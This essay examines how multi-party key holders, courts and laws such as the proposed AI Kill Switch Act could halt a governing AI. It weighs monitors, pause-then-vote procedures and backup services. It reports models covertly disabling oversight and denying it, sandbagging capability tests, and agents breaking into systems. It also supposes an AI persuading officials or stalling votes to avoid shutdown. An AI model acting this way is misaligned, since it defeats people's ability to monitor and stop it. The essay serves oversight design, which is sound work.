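The power to appoint key holders can matter more than the threshold. Suppose each holder under a 6-of-9 rule serves for nine years, one seat falls vacant every year, and a single government fills every vacancy. After four years its appointees can block a shutdown, and after six they can authorize one. If the government can also dismiss holders at will, it could gain both powers almost immediately. No government should control more than three seats, so that none can do either alone.

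Somebody must be able to remove a holder who takes bribes or keeps losing keys. But if a government can dismiss a holder for refusing to sign, it effectively controls that holder's signature. It would be safer to let a court remove holders only for listed reasons, and to suspend removals while a stop order is open for signature. Even then, a removed holder can still sign until the hardware drops their public key. If changing the list of keys requires a quorum, the remaining holders could keep a removed colleague's key active by not signing the change.

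### When may they sign, and on what evidence?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how the law lets people interrupt dangerous machines, from escalators to AI agents. Any power to stop a machine raises four questions: what people can physically stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Threshold signatures help with the question of who may stop it, but do almost nothing for the last two.

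The holders' mandate could be too wide or too narrow. If they may halt the AI for any reason, six bodies that dislike its budget can threaten to switch it off. But if they may act only after listed events, they could miss a gradual change like the one Perez describes, in which an assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time and no single step justifies a stop. The founders could allow five holders to halt the AI on listed safety grounds, and require seven to dissolve it for any reason after a public debate. A yearly review of the AI's decisions would give the holders a better chance of noticing drift.

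A duty to act doesn't ensure that people will. Airline rules require pilots to abandon an unstable landing approach, but Perez cites research showing that pilots do so only about 3% of the time. In February 2026, passengers at a station in Massachusetts walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. So if a listed event occurs, every key holder that doesn't sign should have to publish its reasons within a fixed time.

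The holders also need evidence that the AI hasn't written or edited. In experiments that Perez reviews, models covertly disabled their oversight and later denied it, and some deliberately failed tests of their abilities. The situations were staged, so they show what models can do but not how often they do it. Companies are also a doubtful source because they have a financial interest in keeping their systems running. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI and found that nearly all rely on the regulated company for the relevant knowledge.

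Perez wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and tests, contest the company's findings and get an answer from the supervising authority. Organisations that use an AI should report serious incidents to the authority and the developer at the same time, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to tell the developer first. For a governing AI, hospitals and grid operators could report directly to all nine bodies through a channel the AI doesn't run. The bodies would need their own staff to read the reports, because if the AI summarised them, it could control what the bodies learned.

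### When a key holder dies or dissolves

If a person keeps a key share in a private safe and dies, the share may pass to heirs, or nobody may know where it is. Assigning shares to offices instead of people avoids most of this. For example, a new chief justice takes over the court's share with the job. The outgoing chief justice must still hand over the device and any PIN, preferably in front of witnesses.

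Institutions can disappear too. If one of the countries splits in two, both halves may claim the seat its parliament held. Wong and Wing's protocol can pass shares to a new group of holders, but somebody first has to decide which claimant belongs in that group.

Vacancies can also make the legal threshold differ from the one set in the hardware. Suppose the agreement requires signatures from two thirds of the existing holders, and two of the nine bodies dissolve. Five signatures out of seven now satisfy the agreement, but the hardware still requires six. If four bodies dissolve and nobody replaces them, the hardware will never accept another stop order. Each seat could have a named reserve body that takes over if the seat stays empty for, say, 60 days. The holders would need to install the reserve's key while they still had a quorum.

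### Can a court or state compel a signature?

A court or government may order a holder to sign or not to sign. Some of these orders would be legitimate. If a ministry has promised to sign whenever the AI hides a copy of itself, and inspectors find a copy, a constitutional court might reasonably hold the ministry to its promise. But a government could use similar powers to stop its own parliament or academy from signing. When the founders work out who can block a shutdown order, they should treat all the holders that one state can compel as a single group, even if those holders are formally independent.

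Holders in different countries might receive contradictory orders, so the agreement should name one tribunal to settle disputes. It could also give holders immunity for official acts, as treaties do for staff of many international organisations. Immunity would help against a lawsuit, but much less against police seizing the signing device.

A tribunal could declare a forced signature void, but by then the hardware would have acted on it. After a wrongful halt, the holders can restart the AI. But if a state has forced a blocking set of holders to destroy their shares of the key to the weights, and there is no backup, a ruling cannot restore the weights.

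### A single legal authority

The main alternative to a quorum is to give one official the legal power to order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In early October, Perez reported that it had gone to a House cybersecurity subcommittee and that Congress had not enacted it.

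Under the sponsor's draft of 13 July, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The Secretary may issue an order after determining that one of these events has occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
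- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Perez objects that the Secretary could act only after an incident is complete, when harm may already have happened. This is a fair criticism of the threshold for deaths and damage, but the other three events could occur before anyone is hurt.

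The order must be proportionate to the incident, and can range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance and report to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in a federal appeals court in Washington. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

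A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day. If it earned $20 billion a year from its AI, or about $55 million a day, paying the fine might cost it less than obeying, although the government could also take it to court.

The bill might not apply to a governing AI. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. A public body that ran its own AI and sold nothing would not meet that definition, though the Secretary has to update it every year.

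### One decider or several?

A single official can act quickly and knows that acting is their job. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu as wanting the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down such models. If the Secretary fails to act, Congress knows whom to question, whereas nine bodies can each claim that they were waiting for the others.

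An episode in June 2026 shows both the speed and the danger of a single authority. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, reportedly with only 90 minutes to do so. Nine courts and parliaments sharing the authority could hardly have acted that quickly. But according to Perez, the government published neither the order nor a specific national-security finding justifying it. The government used an export-control order because no US law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Anthropic disputed the need for the order, and full access returned only on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard.

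If one official decides, anyone who takes over that office controls the switch. A president can replace the Secretary, and an AI could avoid shutdown by persuading just that official. This risk may be acceptable for a commercial chatbot because a single official can act faster. But an official who could shut down a governing AI alone would have power over every country that depended on it, so the case for several deciders is much stronger.

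Nobody has settled who should control such a switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists open questions about an "off switch" that could halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They include which authorities should control the switch, what the chain of command would be, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Others are whether a new institution is needed, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and how to prevent an illegitimate power grab through the switch. A k-of-n rule partly answers the last question, and the choice of k helps balance false alarms against missed dangers.

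The number of people needed to order a halt may depend on how long it lasts. A mistaken one-day halt does limited harm if essential services have a backup, so one accountable official could have the power to order a halt of that length. Halting the AI for a month or dissolving it would need a quorum. Similarly, US environmental law lets the regulator issue an emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court first is impracticable.

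### When no party can stop the system alone

The law may authorise an official or a quorum to stop an AI without giving them the means to do it. Perez identifies at least six places where people can interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and stopping one may leave the others working. For example, if the model stops responding, the agent's program can still carry out instructions it has already received.

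Perez's remedy is "plural interruptibility", under which everyone who controls one of these places would have a legal duty to maintain a way to stop the system there and to use it when ordered. This divides the work of carrying out a shutdown, whereas a threshold scheme divides the decision to order one. The two could be combined, with a quorum of the nine bodies signing one order that goes to every operator.

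If a complete stop needs all six places to act, and each operator has an independent 95% chance of complying in time, the stop succeeds only 74% of the time. If either cutting the power or disabling the processors would be enough, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Real systems will be somewhere in between, so the founders should find out before the AI takes office which interruptions can substitute for one another.

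Voluntary cooperation is a weak basis for shutting down an AI. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a coalition to contain it. A participant later recalled that the coalition couldn't force members to do anything, because they would have quit. Perez therefore wants an interruption plan that binds every necessary party before an agent goes into use. Each emergency order should name the activity to stop, give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows a fresh need.

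Each additional place that accepts stop orders creates another chance to forge one. In one documented case, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. Threshold signatures help here because every operator could check the quorum's signature before acting. But an operator in another country might still refuse a valid order unless its own law required it to obey.

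Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and in about 80% of 1,213 incidents nothing had stopped the system. When a stop was possible but missing, cases involving AI agents or physical harm usually lacked the technical capacity to stop the system, while cases involving false information or economic and social harm usually lacked the legal authority. The sample includes only reported harms, so it probably omits many systems that somebody stopped in time. None of the cases tested a quorum.

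### Pause first, vote later

Some AI emergencies will develop faster than any committee can respond. Axios reports that OpenAI aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would go beyond its current 30-minute check by staff. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The software company MuleSoft already sells a switch that blocks the credentials agents need, so an operator can halt anything from one request to a whole company account.

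An automatic pause works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. Anthropic has concentrated on detection, and Axios reports that across ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, its monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. A quorum therefore can't rely on a machine alone to decide when to stop the AI.

California legislators considered a bill with a similar two-stage design for chatbots. Under the PAUSE Act, which did not become law, a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours would have made a companion chatbot stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so the company would have been overseeing itself.

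For a governing AI, the nine bodies could make the later decision themselves:

1. A monitor outside the AI's control detects a listed event and immediately freezes the AI's power to issue new orders. Existing power schedules keep running.
2. Duty officers from two different bodies can lift the freeze together if they find an obvious false alarm. Any one officer can insist that it continue.
3. All nine bodies receive the monitor's records, and have seven days to examine them and hear from the AI's operators.
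4. Five signatures restart the AI, and five signatures on a stop order shut it down fully. If neither side gets five, the freeze continues.

The last rule matters because an AI would benefit from delaying the vote if the freeze expired on its own. Under this design, the AI has to persuade five bodies to sign. A deadlock could still last for months, so the backup for essential services would have to last as long.

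False alarms could turn the vote into a formality. Suppose the monitor raises four false alarms a year, the AI does something dangerous once a decade, and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching it. About one alarm in 80 would then be real, and the holders might start approving restarts without checking them. If the duty officers filter out the obvious errors, the nine bodies will see fewer cases and may take them more seriously. But that would make the officers an attractive target for the AI, so step 2 requires two of them.

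### Systems that people can't do without

Key holders with clear evidence and working keys may still not dare to stop an AI that supplies water and electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that extensive delegation to AI could gradually erode human agency, and that the loss would become permanent if people no longer had a realistic way to restore it. They add that delegation alone doesn't have this effect while people keep real decision rights and can replace the system.

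If a city's tanks hold two days of water and engineers would need five days to restart its desalination plants without the AI, stopping the AI would leave the city without water for three days. The key holders may therefore hesitate even in a serious emergency. More storage or better-trained crews would do more to help them stop the AI than a better signature scheme would.

The harm may also continue after the AI stops. Perez describes an agent that diverts electricity to its own computers and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent wouldn't restart the plants. Somebody also needs a list of the payments and instructions still under way, and the authority to cancel them.

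In the US, the AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. The Secretary would also weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. An earlier version might share the fault that made people stop the current one, so it is a poor backup for a system whose aims are in doubt.

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. Equipment that an AI controls should have a manual stop that anyone nearby can use. Institutions should keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them. For some irreversible actions, such as large transfers or deletions, the law could impose a delay so that a person can intervene. The supervising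 authority would also need a plan for working without the systems it might order people to stop.

A governing AI would need all of these, along with enough staff who can schedule power stations and pay pensions without it. Those skills will fade if nobody uses them. The nine bodies could require each essential service to run without the AI for several days every year, on dates the AI doesn't know in advance. If a service fell below its minimum, the AI should get no further authority over it until the service passes a second test.
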